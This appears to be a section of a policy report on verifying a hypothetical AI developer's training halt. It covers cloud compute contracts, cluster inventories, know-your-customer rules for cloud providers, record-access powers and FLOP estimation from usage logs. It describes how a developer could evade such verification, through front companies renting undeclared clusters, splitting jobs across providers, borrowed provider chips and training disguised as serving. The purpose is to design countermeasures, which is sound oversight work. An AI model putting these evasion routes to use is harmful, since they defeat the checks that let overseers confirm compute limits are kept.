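Anthropic owes its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to its prospectus, which Zinner quotes. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have no such obligation, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Chips can therefore stand idle for ordinary commercial reasons while the developer keeps paying for them.

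At $2 per chip-hour, renting 300,000 chips for six weeks costs about $605 million. Under a minimum-spend contract, the developer may owe that sum whether it uses the chips for training, uses them to serve customers or switches them off, so a steady bill isn't evidence of a secret training run. The bill could also fall because the developer moved the work to another supplier, so a drop isn't good evidence that training has stopped.

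Bills can also rise when a developer has really stopped training. According to Sean's figures, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose about 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.86 billion. A company growing that fast could stop its largest training run and still pay more the following month.

The verifier also cannot work out the number of chips by dividing the bill by a price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.0 billion would rent about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, while at $4 it would rent about 570,000.

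An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's outgoing transfers would get a distorted picture of its dealings with Broadcom and Amazon, because some of the money never passes through a bank account. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent with notes worth up to $42 billion, on which the 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and can choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

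By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contract on 90 days' notice, a term Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's May filing. Anthropic's prospectus adds that the two current agreements first have to run until January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic could give up capacity that costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If it kept paying, it would presumably have some use for the chips, so this bill is better evidence that the chips are being used than a bill under a minimum-spend contract.

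It still doesn't show what the chips are doing. The ninety-day notice period is more than twice as long as a six-week halt, so even a developer that gave notice on the first day would still be paying for the chips, and could still be training on them, well after the halt ended. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX's contract first anyway, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it arrives.

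Invoices are useful more narrowly, for finding payments to companies that aren't on the list. Such a payment is a good reason to ask what the company supplies.

### The invented developer's contracts

The invented developer has simpler arrangements than Anthropic, with four providers and a fleet that stays the same size throughout the halt.

| Provider | H100-equivalents | Sites | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
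| A | 450,000 | 300,000 at one site and 150,000 at another | Minimum spend; exit only after a serious breach |
| B | 300,000 | Three sites of 100,000 | Minimum spend; exit only after a serious breach |
| C | 150,000 | One site | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| D | 100,000 | 60,000 in D's own building and 40,000 that D rents from another company | Six years; 50,000 more chips due in summer 2027 |

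A's larger site holds the 300,000 chips that switch from pretraining to serving, and its smaller site holds the 5,000-chip training cluster. D is the kind of young company that signs a very large contract before it has all the buildings to fulfil it.

### Building the list

The developer first signs a declaration of every cluster that it or any company it controls can use. Each physical cluster should get its own row, because several contracts can cover the same chips. For example, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan for some of Anthropic's leased TPUs in which a specially created company buys the chips from Google, with support from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. One batch of chips could thus appear in the records of its maker, owner, guarantor, tenant and data centre operator. A list organised by contract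 could count the batch five times, or omit it because each party assumed that another would report it.

A row would give:

- the address, and who owns and operates the building;
- who owns the chips, and which company signed the contract for them;
- the type and number of chips, with serial numbers, and how many of them can work together as one machine;
- the dates when the chips arrived and when the contract ends;
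- the site's maximum power supply.

Contracts for chips that haven't arrived go in a separate part of the list with their expected dates.

Next, the verifier asks each provider to list what it supplies to the developer, without showing it the developer's declaration. Otherwise, a provider that didn't want to embarrass its customer could just copy the declaration. The list has to include any buildings that the provider rents from others. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its GPU capacity, according to Sean.

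The verifier should also ask the same question of providers that the developer didn't name. Each would either list what it supplies to the developer or sign a statement that it supplies nothing. This takes little effort for a provider with no such customer. If the developer left a provider off its list, that provider would also have to make a false statement to keep the omission hidden. The verifier could still miss new companies like Volta, because it can only ask providers it knows about.

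Suppose the invented developer lists 92,000 chips at D, and D lists 100,000. The missing 8,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks, enough to break the halt. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a late December delivery that the developer's engineers hadn't begun to use, but the chips go on the list either way. Double counting is also likely. If D and its landlord both declare the 40,000 chips that D rents from the landlord, the total comes to 1,040,000 instead of 1,000,000 until the verifier compares serial numbers.

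Two matching lists could both omit the same cluster, so the verifier also needs records that were made for other reasons. Company filings and invoices are the easiest to get. Chip makers' delivery records are better for counting chips, because only a few companies make the accelerators that frontier developers use, and they know how many they shipped and to whom. If Nvidia shipped 110,000 chips to D, D has to say where the ones missing from the developer's rows are. But these records name only the first buyer, who may later sell or transfer the chips.

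A site's power draw puts an upper limit on the computing it can do. D's 100,000 H100-equivalents should account for about 100 megawatts. If its sites draw 115, D has to show which other customers or equipment use the remaining 15 megawatts. That much power could run 15,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps twice as many if the chips are newer and more efficient, so the verifier must know the exact model of chip at each site before drawing conclusions from a meter.

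Orders for power equipment can also reveal a site before it opens. In November, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) said that Anthropic had taken over from OnePWR, a Texas firm, orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of power generation equipment by an AI company. Generators on that scale could run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a verifier would want to match each generator to an address on the list.

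The verifier should ask separately about indirect arrangements. The developer should name every reseller it buys from, every sublease, every company it controls, anyone who trains models on its behalf, and any hardware it owns outright, including the test machines in its offices. In Lambda's contract with Anthropic, Nvidia holds the lease on the building, supplies the chips and is an investor in Lambda, according to Augment. If the verifier asked Lambda only about buildings leased in Lambda's own name, Lambda could honestly leave this one out.

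The list then needs an update every week. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's capacity will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027. Spread evenly, that is about 87 megawatts a week. Without updates, a list that was complete on the first day of a six-week halt would be missing over 500 megawatts by the last, half the size of the invented developer's entire fleet. The simplest rule is that a new cluster goes on the list before it runs its first job. When chips leave the list, because a contract ends or the developer hands capacity back, the verifier should record who gets them next, in case the developer rents them again through somebody else.

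### How omissions come to light

A supplier can reveal a contract that its customer has not disclosed. In a May filing, SpaceX named Anthropic, the price, the two clusters and the notice period, five months before Anthropic published its own terms. TeraWulf, a data centre company, recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a July filing. Cape Fear Advisors found the debt of the company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic spread across four other companies' filings. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Nscale filed for its own share offering in September, so its documents are another place to compare what the two sides of a contract disclose.

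Matching figures in two companies' financial reports can sometimes suggest that one supplies the other, even when neither names the other. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. SpaceX reported that a "Customer B" had paid it $5,028 million in the third quarter, 34.5% of its revenue. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter and named no supplier. A press report has since identified Customer B as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two figures but drew no conclusion. A verifier with legal powers could ask both companies whether the figures refer to the same deal.

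Filings have gaps, though. The CoreWeave deal appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Private companies such as Volta may publish nothing. Filings also come too late to verify a short halt while it is happening. If a halt runs from January 4 to February 15, companies won't publish their first-quarter results until the spring. The verifier can use filings to check the list at the start, or to find a lie afterwards.

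The biggest weakness of public records is that they are nearly useless for finding an unlisted cluster just large enough to break the halt, though they are good at exposing an unlisted campus. Renting 6,890 H100-equivalents for six weeks at $2 per chip-hour costs about $14 million. Anthropic spent roughly 700 times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and no accounting rule would make it report an item that small separately.

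A developer could keep a cluster off the list by having an undeclared affiliate rent it. For example, people close to the invented developer could set up a company that the developer doesn't formally control, and use it to rent 7,000 chips from a small cloud abroad. Providers A to D would all submit correct lists, every serial number would match, and the power readings at their sites would make sense. The small cloud might even tell the verifier truthfully that it had never heard of the developer. To find this cluster, the verifier would have to establish who is behind the small cloud's customer, or notice that the developer has sent money, code or model weights to a company it didn't list.

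The list is also likely to miss chips that a provider lends to the developer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it. If such a provider let a developer use machines normally reserved for the provider's own research, there might be no contract, invoice or customer account to find. The chips would be in a building the verifier already knew about, and on the provider's books as its own. To catch this, the verifier would have to ask what the provider's own researchers were running. That goes well beyond asking about one customer, and a provider that develops competing AI would probably resist it.

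## Know-your-customer duties and the power to demand records

A small cloud that rents 7,000 chips to an unfamiliar company may never learn that the company is working for the invented developer, because the cloud usually has no duty to find out. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have for decades required banks to establish who a customer is and who is behind it, and since 2021 US officials and researchers have tried to extend these rules to cloud providers. A verifier needs this information to match accounts to the developer. It also needs the right to see how much computing those accounts used, which KYC rules mostly don't provide.

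### From banks to clouds

US banks' duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act. A bank must identify each customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank must then assess how risky the customer is, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

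*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI computing. The checks would apply to any customer whose computing passes a threshold set in FLOP. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total without looking at its code or data. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached 100% without completing the checks.

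The provider would collect the corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For each beneficial owner, it would collect a name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. It would check these details against government registries, and ask what the computing is for and whether the customer is subletting any of the computing. It would also keep a record of every large rental it granted or refused, and report customers that fit a high-risk profile to a new unit in the Department of Commerce.

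Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold was reasonable for telling the government who was building frontier models, which was their purpose, but it is too high for the halt, whose limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A front company that rented 6,890 H100-equivalents on the first day would not trigger the 50% warning until about the last day, just as it broke the limit. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it. This is probably true of ordinary customers, but a developer evading a halt would aim to stay just below it.

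Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split their deposits across days and accounts. This practice is called structuring, and Congress then made it a crime. Compute structuring similarly means splitting or altering a job so that no single provider or account shows its true size or kind. Egan and Heim expected this, and wanted providers to watch for one customer posing as several.

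A KYC check starts with an account and identifies who is behind it, but the verifier needs to find all the accounts that belong to one developer. KYC files make this possible only if every provider has checked all its large customers, including those with no visible link to the developer.

Even then, a front company might pass. FinCEN counts someone as a beneficial owner if they have substantial control of the company or own at least 25% of it. If a former employee of the developer owns all of the front company and runs it, the company can truthfully name that person as its only beneficial owner. Its funding is a better clue. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk, and a new company with no products that spends $14 million on six weeks of computing should raise questions. They also hoped that a federal ownership register, due to start in January 2024, would make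 shell companies less useful. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so a new Delaware shell company doesn't have to file.

The banking rules took a long time to work. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A six-week halt is too short for this kind of learning, so the penalties have to be credible from the start.

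### The US proposal for cloud providers

The US began work on a know-your-customer rule for clouds in January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order required the Department of Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers. The main worry then was hackers who attacked from rented American servers and moved on before anyone could trace them.

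President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, added reporting requirements for AI training. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Within the United States, companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, had to tell the government about current and planned training. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing capacity.

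These domestic reports would have helped a verifier by giving the government a list of the biggest clusters and advance notice of the biggest runs. But the threshold for listing a cluster was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at the precision common in training, so neither of provider D's two sites would have been on the list. The order also relied on developers and cluster owners to report on themselves, and it gave the government no access to a customer's usage logs. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, marks it "now defunct".

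By then Commerce had published its proposal for cloud providers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require every American cloud provider to have a written programme for identifying customers. For a foreign customer, the provider would record names, addresses, beneficial owners, means of payment, contact details, and the internet addresses the customer used to manage the account and when it used them. The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

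The rule "will not apply" to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, which include any company organised under American law and its foreign branches. A provider would have to take reasonable care to confirm that a customer such as OpenAI or Anthropic was American, and would then have no further duty to the government regarding that customer. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary would count as foreign, so the rule might produce records about an American developer's Irish subsidiary but none about its headquarters.

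The duty to report training has the same limit, although the reports would contain much of what a verifier wants. A provider would estimate the number of operations in the run, give its expected start and end dates, and name the type of chip. The provider would have 15 days to file after the deal took place or after it learned of the deal, and 15 days is over a third of a six-week halt. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the government might wait 30 days. The duty also depends on what the provider knows, so a customer that described a training job as serving might never appear in a report.

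Deleting the word "foreign" from the rule would fix only part of the problem. The rule would then produce an identity file on every developer and a report on each large run that a provider knew about, but it still wouldn't give anyone the usage logs needed to check for unreported runs.

AGORA lists the rule as proposed, based on a copy of the text from March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The Commerce Department could presumably still finalize the identity-check requirement. Its legal basis is a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president extended through April 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The training reports have a weaker legal basis because the order that called for them is no longer in force.

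### What binds providers and developers now

None of the main AI rules and agreements below gives a verifier a cloud provider's usage records for an American developer.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Access to a cloud provider's usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's KYC proposal | Proposed in January 2024 | US clouds with foreign customers | None; identity files and some training reports |
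| Commerce's remote-access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | Data centres serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | None for an American developer |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Cloud providers that suspect misuse | Voluntary reports only |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | None |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Companies that put such models on the EU market | None directly; the Commission can ask the developer for documents |
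| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on September 29, 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | None |

Newer US measures still focus on foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from renting abroad the chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in the restricted countries. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempts qualifying American companies, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. These reports might help a verifier list a developer's clusters, for example by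 revealing an American developer's cluster in Malaysia, but they wouldn't show what the cluster was doing.

The Cloud Security Act would let providers tell Commerce when they suspect a customer of misusing their services. Its sponsors have China and other adversaries in mind, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), and one sponsor said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. This suggests that providers are unsure whether they may volunteer such information now. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to a government agency unless the customer consents.

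Without consent, an agency that wants more than basic account details generally needs a court order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the records matter to a criminal investigation. Breaking a voluntary promise to stop training isn't in itself a crime, so a verifier couldn't count on this route. Under the 1986 act, a provider may give records of this kind to a private auditor without a court order, subject to its contract with the customer, but it may not hand over the contents of the customer's files.

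SB 53 instead puts its duties on the developer. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law also forbids materially false statements about how they manage that risk, so California's attorney general might be able to sue over a sham halt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half an hour's rent for the invented developer at $2 per chip-hour. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to what verifying a halt would require. It would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer, American or not, who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

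In the EU AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it, not the cloud company. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also document how much computing the training used and how long it lasted, and the Commission can demand this documentation. A verifier could use it to check a run that the developer admits to. If the developer denies a run, the verifier would want records from the cloud company, but the Commission's power to request documents applies to the developer.

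President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The outside auditor could in principle ask for cloud records, but its task is to assess whether a company's safety controls work. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Google signed, but Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic's other two big cloud suppliers, did not. An executive order on AI security that Trump signed in June similarly tells agencies to work "collaboratively with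 the private sector", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an older power that may be more useful than any of these. When it investigates a possible lie to shareholders, it can subpoena records from other companies, including cloud providers. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so if it announced a halt and secretly kept training, the SEC might eventually obtain the logs this way. But the SEC would need a reason to investigate, and would probably finish long after the halt had ended.

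### Duties to add to the halt clause

The invented developer's halt clause has six paragraphs about what it may run and when. The six below would cover access to records.

The Verifier must issue one identifier for the Developer, and each Provider must attach it to every account, contract and block of chips that it supplies, directly or through a reseller, to anyone bound by paragraph 3. By 21 December 2026, the Developer must name every company it controls, every reseller it buys from, and every contractor that trains models for it or holds its model weights. It must also name their beneficial owners and report any change within two days. A Provider must tell the Verifier before it opens an account for anyone the Developer has named, and before it moves chips into or out of the use of anyone bound by paragraph 3 if such moves within seven days add up to 500 H100-equivalents or more. From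 21 December 2026 until one year after the halt ends, the Developer and each Provider must keep all usage, network, power, access and billing records for these accounts and suspend any automatic deletion. Each Provider must send the records that the Verifier requests to one named official at the Verifier. The Verifier must use them only to judge the halt and must not show one Provider's records to another Provider or to any other developer. A Provider that withholds, alters or destroys records must pay up to twice the Developer's rent for the period of the halt. If the Developer makes a false or incomplete declaration, it must pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

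The identifier matters because a large company rarely has just one account. Its research arm, its foreign subsidiaries and a firm it bought last year may each have a contract under their own name and tax number. The financial industry partly solves this with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose public record also names a company's parent. But each legal entity has its own code, and "parent" depends on whose accounts include the company. The verifier therefore needs a single code for the whole group, including contractors left out of the group's accounts.

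Paragraph 9 adds up transfers over a week to make structuring harder. If the 500-chip threshold applied to each transfer separately, a provider could hand over 400 chips on Monday and 400 more on Tuesday without telling anyone. A block of 500 chips can perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in six weeks, so reaching the clause's limit in that time would take about 14 such blocks. The verifier would hear about the build-up well before it reached that size. The rule only works for companies the developer has named, which is why a false list under paragraph 8 carries the heavier penalty.

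A verifier can only check records that providers have kept, and providers often delete detailed measurements after a few weeks because they take up space and nobody expects to need them. US agencies can already ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but this covers only records that exist when the request arrives, not those the provider will create over the next six weeks. The period covered by paragraph 10 starts two weeks before the halt so that the verifier can see the 300,000-chip run in progress and then see it stop.

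The provider's penalty follows the 2024 proposal, which caps civil fines at the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Six weeks' rent for provider A's 450,000 chips is about $907 million, so A would risk a fine of up to $1.8 billion. The same formula would be too weak for the developer. Renting a hidden cluster of 6,890 chips for six weeks costs about $14 million, and a company might risk a $28 million fine for a head start on its next model. A share of revenue is a better deterrent, and 3% matches the EU AI Act's maximum for large developers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.5 billion.

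### Objections from providers and developers

Cloud customers expect their provider to keep their information confidential. Egan and Heim respond that reporting chip-hours and chip types requires no new intrusion, because the provider's billing system already contains them. This is convincing for their scheme, but to judge whether a job is training, the verifier of a halt will also want measurements of network traffic and activity over time, which reveal far more about a customer than a bill does. The developer's records may also contain information about its own customers, such as the internet addresses their requests come from.

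Limiting the requested fields deals with most of this. The verifier needs to know which chips the accounts held, when, and how heavily the chips and the links between them were used. The request can exclude prompts, answers, training data, weights and internet addresses, which the verifier doesn't need. Other tenants lose little privacy because the request concerns one named customer. They appear in readings for a whole building, such as its power draw, but only as part of a total.

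Trade secrets are harder to protect, because even measurements that include no content can be valuable. A rival could learn from them how fast demand for the developer's models is growing, how often its chips fail, and perhaps when its next training run is due to begin. Several big cloud providers compete with the developers they supply, so their staff shouldn't see what the developer rents elsewhere. If the developer is publicly traded, anyone who reads its usage logs might guess its revenue before it reports earnings, so the verifier's staff should not trade shares in the developer or its providers.

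Cloud contracts usually forbid the provider to disclose a customer's information unless the customer agrees or the law requires it. A provider that voluntarily helped a verifier might therefore breach its contract. The developer can remove this obstacle immediately by signing a consent, and a court order or statute can remove it without the developer's help. A court can also limit which record fields the provider must disclose and hear the developer's objections in private, which is reasonable protection for a company that didn't choose to halt training.

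The longest-standing objection to know-your-customer rules is their cost. When Commerce asked for comments in 2021, most respondents said that new requirements would burden providers, and some suggested that the rules would be ineffective because malicious hackers could get around identity checks. Respondents also reported that cloud providers collected no standard set of customer information, though most asked for at least an email address and a means of payment. To indicate what a mature system costs, Egan and Heim point to the estimated $40.7 billion that US financial institutions spent in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

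The burden on clouds was expected to be much lighter, since only a few rich companies offered enough computing to matter. Anthropic's deal with the newly launched Volta undermines that reasoning, but a company with a $10 billion contract can afford a compliance officer. For a small provider that doesn't supply the developer, the halt requires little more than searching its accounts and signing a statement.

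Searching for one named customer saves effort, but it won't find a front company. To find one, small clouds would have to check everybody who rents a lot of chips. If the duty applied only above 500 H100-equivalents, it would cover customers who spend about $8.8 million a year or more, at $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim point out that buyers of large amounts of computing usually negotiate with a sales team, and that the provider may already look into them to make sure it gets paid. Asking who owns the company, where its money comes from and whose models it will run seems a modest addition to a sale of that size.

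### A signed waiver or a power to compel

The quickest way to get the records is for the developer to sign a waiver allowing each provider to give them to the verifier. A waiver needs no new law, removes the problems with the Stored Communications Act and the contract, and can cover a cloud in a country where an American court order would have little force. Anthropic could have published one with its November announcement.

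A waiver allows the provider to hand over records but doesn't require it to. The provider has to agree separately, although a customer that pays it $907 million every six weeks can probably persuade it. The developer might also withdraw its consent if the records become embarrassing. Paragraph 6 of the halt clause already provides a remedy by extending the halt if the verifier lacks complete records, so a developer that withdrew its waiver would risk up to six more weeks of halted training. The developer and the providers could also sign a contract that includes the penalties in paragraph 12, though a court might refuse to enforce a sum that looked like punishment instead of compensation.

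A legal power to demand records would be stronger than a waiver, mainly because it would also cover those who have signed nothing. The developer's front company hasn't signed a waiver, and the small cloud provider that serves it has no contract with the developer. An official who could demand records from any provider, about any account with a plausible link to the developer, would have some chance of finding both companies. A government that orders a halt against the developer's wishes would need this power from the first day, since it couldn't expect a waiver.

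The drawback is that such rules can take years to adopt. Trump ordered a know-your-customer proposal in January 2021, Commerce asked for comments that September and published the proposal in January 2024, and it apparently still isn't final. Congress could act faster in an emergency, but nobody could count on a new power by January 4. Verification of the hypothetical developer's halt will therefore have to rely on waivers. The verifier can get good records for the accounts on the list, but will have to depend on tips, invoices and chance for any others.

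American law also doesn't reach a foreign cloud that has no business in the US. Export controls might reach it indirectly, because it probably wants American chips. According to Baker McKenzie, a Commerce rule that took effect in January 2026 allows case-by-case review of some chip exports to China only if the exporter meets conditions that include KYC and safeguards on remote access. Commerce could attach similar conditions to chips bound for small clouds in other countries, and require those clouds to answer a verifier's questions about any customer that rents more than 500 of the chips.

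## Usage logs and how to calculate computation from them

Once the developer has signed its waivers, the verifier can ask each provider for usage logs, which are records of which chips the developer held, when, and how heavily it used them. The verifier can use these logs to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then compare the estimate with the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in the halt clause. The calculation is a single multiplication, but one of its inputs, utilisation, is often missing or wrong.

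### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identifies four layers of data that cloud providers collect, apart from details of who the customer is. It draws on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies.

Billing records show what hardware a customer reserved and for how long, but not whether the chips were used. Every provider has these records, and a customer would find them hard to alter. They set an upper limit on computation. For example, 5,000 H100s reserved for a week could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision, if they ran at their theoretical peak the whole time.

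Within a cluster, providers measure power draw and the traffic between servers, mainly to spot faults. These readings show which chips were busy and which were exchanging data. Chips that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job. A customer could change a job to disguise these patterns, but this would probably slow the job down.

Readings from inside each server show how busy the chips' arithmetic units were and how fast data moved in and out of their memory. The verifier can use these readings to estimate how much computation the chips actually did, rather than the most they could have done. Only some providers collect these readings.

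The customer's code, data and settings would show what a job was for. Providers normally can't keep or inspect these, so the verifier would have to get them from the developer.

### The formula

The standard calculation is:

computation (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation here means the operations a chip performs as a share of its theoretical peak. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one chip running for a day performs

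989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 86,400 × 1 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by this figure gives about 29,000 H100-days, which could be 29,000 chips running for one day or 690 chips running for six weeks. The clause's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 290,000 H100-days, which the hypothetical developer's million chips could reach in seven hours.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. In one example, a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is reasonable for deciding whether a model falls under a rule.

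With the same 30% error, the verifier can't rule out a forbidden run by subtracting the FLOP of all known jobs from Provider D's total. D's 100,000 chips can deliver about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, and 30% of that is more than four times the clause's limit. The verifier should instead subtract chip-hours, which a provider can count almost exactly, and convert to FLOP only for individual jobs and for any chip-hours left over.

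Even for a single job, the computation a developer reports may differ from what the chips perform, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations. The count used to verify a halt should include them, because a developer could otherwise use them to explain away a 50% discrepancy.

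### Number formats, sparsity and utilisation

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100's peak doubles to 1,978 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 14,600 H100-days. The Commission counts operations the same at any precision. If the halt uses the same rule, the permitted training cluster could exceed the limit by using 8-bit numbers. In six weeks, its 5,000 chips would perform about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit work, but 1.4 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. Usage logs may not record the number format. Unless the developer can show which format a job used, the verifier should assume the fastest one the chip supports.

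Sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a model's weights, can also distort the estimate. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half the multiplications if the zeros follow a regular pattern, and Nvidia often advertises the peak speed with this feature on. A verifier who used that figure for an ordinary job would double the estimate. The estimate needs no such correction for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because the formula measures the work the chips do, and unused weights add none.

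Developers can miscalculate utilisation when they work it out from a model's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a 288-chip training job at Nvidia that reported 54% utilisation, when counters on the chips measured 26%. The training software had overlooked a step that compresses the data before it reaches parts of the model, so it counted about three times too many operations.

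Their own method needs nothing from the customer's code:

utilisation ≈ (cycles with matrix units active ÷ all cycles) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in a modern AI model. If they are active in half the cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum clock speed, utilisation is about 40%. Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on 608 training jobs. For jobs on 768 chips or more, its results differed from the software's figures by less than five percentage points on average. The method can't detect the number format, so the verifier needs another source for that.

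A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run large job. Nvidia reviewed a group of its internal clusters and found that training averaged only about 20%. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 58,000 H100-days.

Some cloud dashboards use the word "utilisation" differently. *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses it to mean the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip could score 100% on this measure while performing a tenth of the operations it is capable of. If the verifier put that score into the formula for a serving job, it would calculate ten times as much computation as the job actually performed, and the developer could hide a training run in the difference.

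### TPUs and Trainium chips

The verifier converts another chip into H100-equivalents by dividing that chip's peak speed by the H100's peak speed in the same number format. The table uses the makers' published speeds without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | H100-equivalents | 8-bit peak | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 | 1,978 | 1 |
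| Nvidia GB200 (each GPU) | 2,500 | 2.5 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 2.3 | 4,614 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 0.67 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 0.68 | 2,517 | 1.3 |

A Trainium3 is equivalent to about twice as many H100s in 8-bit work as in 16-bit work, so a log should give the number and type of the actual chips, and the verifier should convert them to H100 equivalents.

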